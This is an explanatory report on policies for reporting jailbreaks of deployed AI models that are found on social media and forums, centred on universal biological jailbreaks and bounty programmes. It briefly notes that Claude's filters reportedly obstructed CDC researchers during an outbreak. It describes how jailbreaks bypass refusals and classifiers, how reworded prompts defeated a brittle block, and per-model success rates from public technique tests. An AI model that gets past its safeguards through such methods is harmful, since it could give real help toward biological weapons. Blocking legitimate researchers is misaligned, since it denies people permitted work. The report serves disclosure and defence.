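# Reporting jailbreaks found on social media and forums: disclosure policy for deployed AI models

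## What a jailbreak is and why biological threats get their own reporting route

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude family of AI models, began accepting public reports of one kind of failure in its models' safeguards, "universal jailbreaks for ASL-3 uses of concern". Anthropic (2025) used the phrase for jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats, and accepted reports of those found on public platforms or forums such as social media. The announcement came at the end of a post about a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws. Anyone who came across a working method posted by someone else could report it, without being one of the testers invited to attack Claude's defences for the bounty.

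The route was still open the following spring. Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (16 March 2026) links to a form for universal jailbreaks of this kind, and the wording there no longer mentions where the person found the method. The page directs readers to a separate policy for ordinary security flaws, such as those that expose user data or company systems. To choose the right route, a person therefore has to know what the terms in the invitation mean.

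### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, meaning everything that keeps the model from helping with serious harm. Some sources call it a "bypass." The user types a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should have refused, and doesn't have to break into a system or steal a password.

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Developers often set their filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak "minor" if it unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. If that behaviour is harmful, Anthropic typically rates the jailbreak as low to moderate in severity, although developers have no agreed scale for this. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across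 a wide range of harmful requests.

Anthropic has used both broader and narrower definitions of a "universal" jailbreak. In its bounty post, it described a method that works consistently across many topics. In its Risk Report of February 2026, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose, it required only that the method carry over from one question to another within the domain of concern. Under that definition, a jailbreak that works only for biology still counts. The jailbreak must also leave the model's abilities largely intact, according to the Risk Report, because many jailbreaks produce vague or wrong answers. A jailbreak can have either property to a greater or lesser degree.

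Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it expects that a non-expert would need months to make a biological weapon and would ask the model dozens of questions along the way. A jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model much less capable, would not help such a person much. Anthropic admits that this could be wrong. Someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, and the company writes that it has no confident view on whether that would work. If it would, some of the narrow jailbreaks that fall outside the invitation matter more than Anthropic assumes.

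### ASL-3 and the biological uses of concern

"ASL" stands for AI Safety Level. The term comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that the company first issued in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, explains that the policy originally defined levels of capability and required certain protections for each level, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

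ASL-3 was Anthropic's package of security and deployment measures for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was that capable, but acted as a precaution because it could not rule this out. The security measures were chiefly meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The deployment measures addressed misuse by people with ordinary access to the model, including through jailbreaks.

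The deployment standard, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints in full, required the company to make its model robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It had seven criteria:

- a map of the likely threats
- several layers of defence
- adversarial testing
- rapid repair
- monitoring
- rules for giving trusted users a less restricted model
- equivalent protection where another company hosts the model

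Rapid repair is the criterion most relevant to public reports. Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep the whole system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. The criteria do not mention a public inbox, but a company has to learn of a jailbreak before it can fix it. The lower ASL-2 standard, which still applied, already called for ways to report harmful answers from inside the product.

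Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 but kept the term "ASL-3" in a reduced role. According to the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for the protections on its existing models. It no longer uses them to define what future models will need, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. In the same document, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including bug bounties and threat intelligence. The February Risk Report listed four models under ASL-3, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

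The capability threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the invitation covers only biological weapons. At launch, Anthropic's ASL-3 filters dealt only with these, so the invitation's "uses of concern" are requests for information that would help someone make or use a biological weapon. General biology is not included, and the ASL-3 measures did not aim to stop people from looking up single, widely available facts. Anthropic's Risk Report puts biology first because robust defences are hard to build, an attack might come without early warning, and a pathogen with pandemic potential could do enormous damage even if attempts are rare. It would probably take many smaller chemical attacks to reach a comparable scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

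A separate reporting route is justified only if a model without safeguards is more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Anthropic tested this in a controlled trial that gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, the other had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, or about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8 times, which falls within the margin of error and helps explain why the company would not rule out the risk. However, every plan contained critical failures, and Anthropic concedes that a score on a written plan is hard to translate into what a real attacker could do over months. The trial does support the more modest claim that a model of this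 kind, with its safeguards removed, gives people help they did not already have from the internet.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers usually combine several imperfect barriers, an approach called defence in depth, so that if a jailbreak attempt gets past one, another may stop it.

The innermost barrier is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. For many models this is most of the protection, and it is weak. Anthropic writes in the Risk Report that many highly effective universal jailbreaks are already widely known, and that they get around trained refusal in most current AI models when there is no additional filter.

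That further filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic wrote down which uses to prohibit, which are permissible but close to dangerous ones, and which are plainly fine. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained its classifiers on them. A universal jailbreak against an ASL-3 model has to beat both the model and the classifiers, which is much harder than beating the model alone. The filters can also hinder legitimate work. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes a case in which Claude's restrictions reportedly got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a disease outbreak.

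Monitoring can use slower, more powerful classifiers to search past conversations for jailbreaks that the live filters missed. By February 2026 Anthropic had de-emphasised this because the results rarely gave it enough to act on. It continued to pay outside firms to search for jailbreaks on the deep and dark web, including the black markets where people sell them. A company that monitors its own traffic less has a greater need for outsiders to report the jailbreaks they see.

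Finally, developers can act against accounts. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, banned users over conversations about poisons and biological weapons, some of which outside experts had judged dangerously accurate. Account controls can also loosen restrictions, as when Anthropic lets certain vetted users, including a large life sciences company, work without the classifiers.

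A safeguard layer protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a later Risk Report, from August 2026, and describes an eleven-month gap in which no jailbreak was needed to avoid the filters.

Outside tests give some idea of how well the layers withstand determined users. In July 2026, researchers at Cisco, the networking company, obtained potentially dangerous biological answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini within five conversational turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88%. These rates are worrying, but one such answer after five turns falls short of the months of reliable help that Anthropic's scenario requires. The tests are therefore better evidence that limited jailbreaks are easy to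 find than that universal ones are.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

Ordinary software has had established ways to report flaws for decades, but whether the same rules fit AI models is disputed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel of any kind. It treats the choice of rules as an open question. AI flaws may need their own rules because they exploit patterns a model has inferred rather than code a programmer wrote. Or a vendor may reasonably keep its existing policy, as long as it can describe each flaw as a breach of a traditional security goal, such as keeping attackers from running their own code on its servers. The second position looks weak for biological jailbreaks, because the servers work as intended, no data leaks, and the harm lies entirely in what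 the answer says.

A jailbreak is also just text, so reusing one may take no more than copying and pasting. Exploit code for software circulates too, but it generally needs a vulnerable target and some skill to run. Anthropic's testing suggested that finding a universal jailbreak takes experts considerable effort, but a single public post can let people use one they could not have found themselves.

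Language models also usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore report success rates, where a software tester could often just say that the exploit works. A developer who tries a reported jailbreak twice and gets two refusals has learned little about whether it works. The person who found it may also have trouble confirming it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, points out that users of a hosted service often cannot tell which version they are using, and that a problem may be impossible to reproduce once the developer has changed something.

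A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives this as a reason for shared reporting centres that would pass each report to everyone it affects. Many software flaws affect only one product, but some are in a component that many products share. *FLARE-AI* describes a formal protocol that security researchers have developed for coordinating several vendors at once in such cases. With jailbreaks, there may be no shared component that identifies the affected models, so someone has to try the method on each one.

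Anthropic stresses in *Redeploying Fable 5* that software vulnerabilities are generally more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks, and notes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A programmer can often fix a vulnerability permanently by correcting a faulty line of code. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak is to generate many variations on the reported attack and train a classifier to block them all. Anthropic found that this substantially reduces the success of attacks that resemble the original but does less against those that don't, so jailbreaks as a class remain possible.

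The last difference is specific to subjects like biology. Testers can prove a software flaw harmlessly, and many follow the custom of making the target machine open its calculator. The obvious proof that a biological jailbreak works is a correct answer to a dangerous question. Such an answer is an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm by spreading, but a wrong answer proves much less. Anthropic withholds details even of the threats it has prioritised because it fears encouraging attempts, and it has cut passages from its Risk Report for public safety reasons.

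### Disclosure and the people involved

Software security has two main traditions for handling a newly found flaw. In one, coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes only after a repair or an agreed date. According to *FLARE-AI*, the security community has developed this practice and its supporting routines over three decades.

Full disclosure means publishing the working method without waiting for a fix. It took hold on security mailing lists in the 1990s, among researchers who believed vendors ignored private reports and would act only under public pressure. Supporters also believed users had a right to know about the danger so they could protect themselves.

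A jailbreak that is already on social media fits neither tradition well, because the person who reports it usually did not discover it. This report uses "finder" for both the person who discovers a jailbreak and the person who comes across one, though they may not know each other. The discoverer in effect chose full disclosure by posting it, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms. Someone who comes across the post has no secret to keep and no publication date to negotiate, and can only decide whether to report it.

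The developer receives the report, checks it and repairs what it can. Rival developers may have the same weakness without knowing it, and Cisco's success against three companies' models suggests this is a real possibility. Governments have an interest because the harm is a matter of national security. In June 2026, after a jailbreak report led to the suspension of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic promised to notify the relevant US officials of significant jailbreaks.

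The platform hosting the post, unlike the developer, can take it down. But its moderators may not recognize a jailbreak, which can look like a block of odd text with no mention of biology. Readers may also have copied the post elsewhere before the platform removes it.

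## Whether to accept reports of jailbreaks that are already public

Reviewing reports of already-public jailbreaks takes staff time, even though anyone can read the methods, and several people may report the same post on the same day. But if a developer refuses these reports, it may leave a working method in use only because someone published it before anyone reported it.

The main argument for accepting reports of public jailbreaks is that the harm has already begun. When a finder reports a private discovery, the developer usually has some time to fix it because few people know the method. Once the method is on a forum, anyone who wants to misuse the model can copy it and keep using it until the developer fixes the model, and rejecting the report doesn't remove the post.

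Reporting a public jailbreak does almost nothing to spread it. The developer has to guard one more copy of the method in its inbox, but an attacker has easier places to find it. Outsiders together also read far more than a developer's staff can, because they belong to private chat groups, speak more languages and come across posts by accident.

How much these arguments are worth depends on how long public jailbreaks last and whether they work.

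### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

The most detailed record of jailbreaks on forums is now dated, as it covers ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly from users' tags on their own posts, then checked the results by hand. That left 1,405 jailbreaks, about 9% of the total, from 803 accounts.

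Most of these jailbreak prompts did not spread widely. The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 groups. Nine in ten groups held fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days on average. The eleven larger groups reached seven sources and lasted 208 days on average. Nobody knows how many people used the prompts in that time, but a report in the first few weeks of a 208-day run would have given the developer a chance to respond while the prompts were still circulating.

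The researchers tested five prompts from each of the eleven large groups on six models. They used 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited, and asked each question five times. GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and 69% with one. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days.

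The 41% is so high because the prohibited categories included financial advice and political lobbying, which the models often helped with anyway. Biological weapons were not a separate category. The study is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the jailbreaks were, though it is good evidence that effective ones stayed public for months.

Popularity also did not reliably predict how well a jailbreak worked. Of 129 prompts that the researchers sampled from outside the large groups, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. A developer that watched only for widely shared posts would have missed these.

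The prompts then mostly stopped working on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The average success rate for the large groups fell to 10%, and the best prompt's rate was 48%. The model refused even to add one and one when the question was placed inside a known jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. The safeguard was brittle, and rewording the best prompts brought success back up to as much as 86%. Still, the drop suggests that a developer can make public jailbreaks much less effective once it knows of them.

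It is unclear how OpenAI learned of the jailbreaks. The researchers had sent their findings to OpenAI and three other model developers, but only one, LMSYS, had acknowledged them by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

### Public techniques against the models of 2026

A prompt that jailbroke GPT-3.5 in 2023 is a poor guide to what works now. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI systems, ran in June and July 2026. The team assembled 67 jailbreak techniques. Most came from published papers, code repositories, and the social media, forums and chat servers where people trade such methods, and the team devised a few itself. Some can carry a harmful request on their own, and others only strengthen, disguise or follow up an attack.

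The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team tried 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 that one experienced tester put together by hand. It usually adapted a public method rather than copying a prompt word for word, because it expected developers to have already blocked the exact text of widely shared prompts. The team did not test that expectation, though it fits what happened to GPT-3.5.

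The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, the researchers first tried an attack on eight harmful requests and dropped it unless it succeeded on at least half. They repeated this with 24 new requests. They then tried the remaining attacks on the full set of 72, and counted an attack as universal for that domain if it succeeded on at least three quarters of them. An attack succeeded on a request only if automated graders agreed that the model had complied, stayed on the subject and given enough of the harmful content.

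| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, built by hand | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the hand-built attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. But many of the 448 are variations on the same few ideas, so the total overstates the number of separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues allow for this in a second estimate of the cost, for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and stops at the first success. Excluding biology, that cost is between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The ranking of the models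 does not change.

The $14,200 figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower bound, because the team found no jailbreaks and so could not calculate a cost per jailbreak. It uses the "rule of three", which says that if *n* attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The figure is roughly what it would cost to find a jailbreak that rare with FAR.AI's tools and techniques, and someone with a better method might spend much less.

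The results for biology, the subject of Anthropic's invitation, look better. The random search produced no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models, and the hand-built attacks produced none for Grok 4.5 either. But these results are less reliable than they look, because the automated graders were least accurate on biology. FAR.AI staff labelled a sample of answers themselves and found that the graders had missed 20 of 60 successful biological ones. If the graders missed a third of the successes for every jailbreak, one that worked every time would score only 67% and fail the test. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the same method found ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

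A search with a fixed list of techniques also can't show that a model is secure. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which can work better against strong defences but cost too much to run at this scale. Human experts also adjust as they go. Xander Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to the summary of Davies's talk in *State of Jailbreaks*, expert testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, taking five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct or would have helped a real attacker.

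FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching. A developer whose model is vulnerable to these jailbreaks has good reason to want reports of them. Most jailbreaks that people find on forums probably don't work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so a report of the rare one that does is more useful to those developers but harder to pick out.

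### Noise and duplicates

A form open to everyone will collect many prompts that don't work. In the 2023 data, 79% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, and commenters on their posts often argued about whether the prompt worked. Anthropic has shown some concern about the volume of reports. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company kept the bounty invite-only so that it could give testers timely feedback.

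A developer can automate much of the sorting of reported jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimates that confirming a jailbreak succeeds three quarters of the time takes about 103 attempts. An attacker who runs all 103 on every candidate would spend $925 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in a typical domain. Trying each candidate on eight requests first, to weed out the failures, cuts the cost to $164. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost falls from about $3,300 to $393. A developer can screen doubtful prompts in the same way, and it doesn't pay retail prices for its own model.

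Duplicates are even easier to spot, because software can count how many characters differ between two texts, which is how Shen and colleagues formed their groups. It is safer for the developer to group similar reports and test each one than to discard the near-copies, because a slightly different version can work after the original is blocked, as the reworded prompts of 2023 showed. A sudden increase in similar reports may also mean that a method is spreading.

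Automation does not help with a report that contains only a screenshot and a boast.

### False claims and the Fable 5 dispute

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a public jailbreak claim from June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. They described a method that used several AI agents, and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. They also posted several screenshots and what they said were the model's hidden instructions. A separate jailbreak report, from Amazon, led to Fable 5's suspension the same month.

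An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. After examining the examples, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public and gave no meaningful help towards real harm. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and reported no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

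The outputs from another model may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, the less capable model to which Fable 5 passes sensitive requests. A user could mistake an Opus 4.8 answer for Fable 5's. SecurityWeek describes this fallback but doesn't report which model produced the disputed answers.

Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic used the word only for a method that defeats the core safeguards, above all the separate classifiers, and gives meaningful help with something like a biological weapon. Many people use a broader definition that includes coaxing a model to continue after it has refused, which Anthropic's definition excludes as a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. The jailbreaker may have got past the model's refusals, as claimed, while the classifiers kept working, as Anthropic claimed.

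No independent party settled the factual dispute. Anthropic was better placed to know because it could examine its own usage records, but it also had a new product to defend. An outside expert could have judged whether the answers went beyond public sources. The usage review is harder to assess from outside, and such a review can only be as reliable as the company's ability to recognise a successful jailbreak. The two sides also had no agreed severity scale. Anthropic proposed one only later, as SecurityBrief UK reported.

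The case shows that false or inflated claims are a real burden, but Anthropic would have had to examine this one even if it refused such reports, because the claim was public and a journalist asked about it. A reporting channel at least lets the developer ask for better evidence than a screenshot. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who report jailbreaks by email to include enough detail for the company to replicate the problem. Anthropic can run the full prompt if the reporter supplies it, and has good reason to give the claim the lowest priority if the reporter won't.

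### The temptation to post first

Accepting reports of public jailbreaks might also encourage people to publish them. If a developer treats posted jailbreaks the same as private ones, the discoverer can get attention for posting a jailbreak and still get credit for reporting it. If the developer also pays for public finds, one person could post a jailbreak and a friend could claim the reward.

The simplest policy is to accept reports of both public and private jailbreaks but reward only the private ones. Anthropic's arrangements come close to this. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a novel universal jailbreak, and participants sign an agreement not to disclose their methods without permission, even after a repair. Anthropic's public reporting form mentions no payment. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants the money therefore has good reason not to publish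 it.

One stated aim of the bounty is to encourage people to use a single legitimate channel for "publicly available jailbreaks". However, Anthropic does not define "novel", so a participant who finds a jailbreak in an obscure chat group can't tell from the published terms whether it would qualify for payment.

Some people post jailbreaks for an audience or because they object to the safeguards, and a $35,000 reward that requires silence may not appeal to them. Refusing reports of public jailbreaks won't change their minds either. It would mostly affect people who see the post and have no connection to its author.

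### Whether developers should do their own searching

One could reasonably expect a company that sells a model to look for attacks on it rather than rely on unpaid volunteers. This is feasible, since five researchers covered 14 sources in the 2023 study. Anthropic already hires outside firms to do some of this work.

This is a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one against accepting reports. Some of the important places where people share jailbreaks are hard to monitor. Joining a Discord server requires an invitation link, and Shen and colleagues found users there who asked others not to repost jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. One group of related prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A company that monitored only the open web could have been months late, while any member of the server could have reported the prompts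 on the first day. A hired investigator could also join the server, but would first have to know that it existed.

Developers can also miss less popular prompts. Shen and colleagues note that finding the effective prompts among the many in circulation takes a lot of time and labour. Three prompts from outside the large groups, two from Discord and one from a website, still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, after OpenAI had blocked most of the others.

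### The choices open to a developer

A developer can choose not to have a reporting channel, as more than a third of the vendors in the disclosure study described earlier had done. This saves work and does no harm until a serious jailbreak appears. Then people who want to help have to guess at an address and may hear nothing back, as happened to the researchers in 2023. Saving that work is hard to justify for a company whose model could give real help with a biological weapon.

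An unpaid form is the next cheapest choice. Anthropic offers one but doesn't promise a reply by any particular time. This kind of form suits someone who has come across another person's post, because they have done little work and mainly need somewhere to send a link. It does less to attract a skilled tester who has spent weeks on a new method.

A paid channel suits a tester who finds an unpublished jailbreak, and a secrecy agreement keeps the method from spreading. Paid reporting is poorly suited to public posts because the developer would be paying for a discovery that the reporter didn't make. A small payment for the first useful report of a public jailbreak might be defensible, but even that gives people a reason to post jailbreaks in order to report them.

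Monitoring by the developer gives the work to the party responsible for it, and it can catch jailbreaks that no well-meaning person sees, including those for sale. It costs money continuously, even when it finds nothing, and works least well in closed groups.

Anthropic uses several routes to find out about jailbreaks. Besides the form, the bounty and the hired monitors, its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues, and open channels with researchers. The routes fill one another's gaps, but they also overlap. Someone with a link to a biological jailbreak could send it to the form or to the email address, which doesn't fit well with the aim of having one central channel.

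A developer with no process in place would do best to start with the unpaid form and automatic testing of each submission. Together they are cheap and filter out most low-quality reports. Paid testing and monitoring make more sense as the model becomes more capable and its safeguards get stronger, because the jailbreaks that still work will be rarer and harder for casual users to find.

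## Setting up a reporting channel: scope, payment, secrecy and legal protection

A developer setting up a reporting channel, even a simple web form, has to decide which jailbreaks to accept and from whom, whether to pay for them, and what a reporter may tell other people. It also has to decide how to treat someone who broke the terms of service to find the problem, and how soon to reply to reports.

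Developers have had little time to settle these questions. When Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. That claim was slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an earlier invite-only programme that paid for such findings.

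### What to accept

The large public programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic runs a security bounty on HackerOne, a platform through which companies collect and pay for reports of flaws. Under its May 2026 terms, the bounty covers only infrastructure and code, and jailbreaks have to be reported by email. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which covers misuse that isn't a conventional security flaw, such as an attacker using text to take control of someone else's AI agent, but also excludes jailbreaks.

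The reason seems to be that jailbreaks have no simple fix. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI requires that a clear set of steps could fix each reported issue, and won't reward requests for general product improvements. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes a similar argument from Google and rejects it, on the grounds that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research non-profit, and has reported jailbreaks to several developers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose tests of public techniques appeared earlier.

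Such a block is only partial, as Anthropic found with its own classifiers, but it is still worth having if the alternative is a working biological jailbreak on a public forum. Because a permanent fix is difficult, the developer should not promise one, but it should still accept the report.

Excluding trivial jailbreaks is easier to defend. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or returns information that is easy to find with a search engine. Anthropic's open form excludes far more, accepting only universal jailbreaks for biological threats. This reduces the number of reports, but the reporter has to judge whether a method is universal. Someone can't tell that from a single screenshot, and trying the method on a range of dangerous questions would be a bad way to find out. A developer could limit the form by subject, ask for anything that might be universal, and do the testing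 itself.

OpenAI's bounty programs leave larger gaps. Suppose someone finds a biological jailbreak for ChatGPT on a forum. OpenAI's public bounty excludes it, and its biology bounty accepts reports only from people the company has already approved. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a definite remedy, but the person can't know in advance whether the jailbreak will qualify.

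Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint explaining why the content was unlawful in their country. Neither option has a place to describe the method that produced the answer. SpaceXAI's bounty program directs reports of "model issues" to an email address. Meta wants reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Meta doesn't mention jailbreaks in its published scope, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave list it among the companies that explicitly exclude them.

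They also claim that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to report a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreak directly to a developer. That is wrong for biological jailbreaks at Anthropic, which has the open form. The claim is closer to the truth for the other three kinds. Even Anthropic's directions are confusing, because its policy on security flaws and its newer bounty terms give different email addresses for reporting jailbreaks.

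### Who may report

Anyone can use Anthropic's open form, but OpenAI and Anthropic choose who joins their paid biology programmes. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic takes applications all year and admits people through HackerOne.

There are good reasons to be selective about who can take part. Anthropic gives its participants the harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer, and free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers. Giving the questions to anyone who asked would be reckless, and the free access could be expensive. In 2024 Anthropic planned to open its bounty more widely. It has since made the programme permanent, but still decides who can join.

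None of this vetting is useful for a report of somebody else's post, and some of the usual legal terms would obstruct such reports. Anthropic's security bounty requires reporters to confirm that they are the rightful author of the work they submit. This makes sense when money is at stake, but a person forwarding a stranger's prompt couldn't truthfully agree to it. A channel for already-public jailbreaks should ask only where the reporter found the method and whether they know who wrote it.

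Anthropic has gone furthest towards open reporting in cybersecurity. In July 2026 it launched a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

| Programme | Jailbreaks in scope | Who may report | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
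| Anthropic: open form | Universal, biological | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic: invited bounty | Universal, biological | Approved applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA, even after a repair |
| Anthropic: cyber programme | Cyber, Fable 5 only | Anyone | None | No NDA; reporter coordinates publication date |
| OpenAI: Bio Bounty Program | Universal, biological | Approved applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
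| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | None, with possible exceptions | Public programme | Case by case for exceptions | Not stated for exceptions |
| Meta: bug bounty | None named | Public programme | $500 minimum for eligible flaws | Meta's disclosure policy |
| Google: in-product feedback, per Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Harmful answers, not methods | Any user | None stated | None stated |
| SpaceXAI: email address, per Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Model issues in general | Anyone | None stated | None stated |

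In 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched 0DIN, a programme that pays for jailbreaks and other flaws in other companies' models. Testers can therefore earn money for a jailbreak even if the model's developer offers no reward, but Mozilla then holds the method and has to pass it on safely.

### Whether to pay, and how much

The usual argument for paying is that a reward gives people who find flaws a reason to report them instead of exploiting them. Anthropic has argued, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeat, that without a legitimate and well-paid way to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a method on the black market. It is hard to judge how well a bounty competes with that market without knowing what its buyers pay.

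Rewards have risen quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024, then raised the figure to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 by March 2026. Over the same period, it narrowed the bounty's scope from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cybersecurity to biology alone. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) announced the company's first biology campaign in July 2025, with a reward of $25,000. OpenAI kept that figure for two more campaigns and then doubled it in July 2026. The increases may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, but companies also compete for a small number of skilled testers.

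Even so, companies can pay much more for ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's maximum for exceptional critical findings is more than three times its reward for a biological jailbreak. Meta offers up to $300,000 for flaws in the protected environment where WhatsApp processes private data. Prices also depend on how many people can find a flaw and who else would buy it, so the gap doesn't show that these companies consider a data leak worse than help with a biological weapon. But a tester who is good at both kinds of work has a financial reason to choose security.

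The best public evidence of what paying for jailbreaks can produce comes from a challenge Anthropic ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the rules and results. Anthropic put its new classifiers on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited people to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight using different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with one universal jailbreak.

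The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, or nearly 900 each on average. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one the organisers called borderline-universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, well above the advertised $30,000. The testing was cheap, at about 18 cents per interaction.

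An open contest may not always produce so much for so little money. The participants had a new target, a deadline and a public prize, and most of them earned nothing. HackerOne's enthusiasm is also unsurprising, because it sells programmes of this kind. The challenge does show that a large group of outsiders can find universal jailbreaks in a classifier system within days, though few of them will. A developer that had asked only a dozen testers might well have missed all four winning teams.

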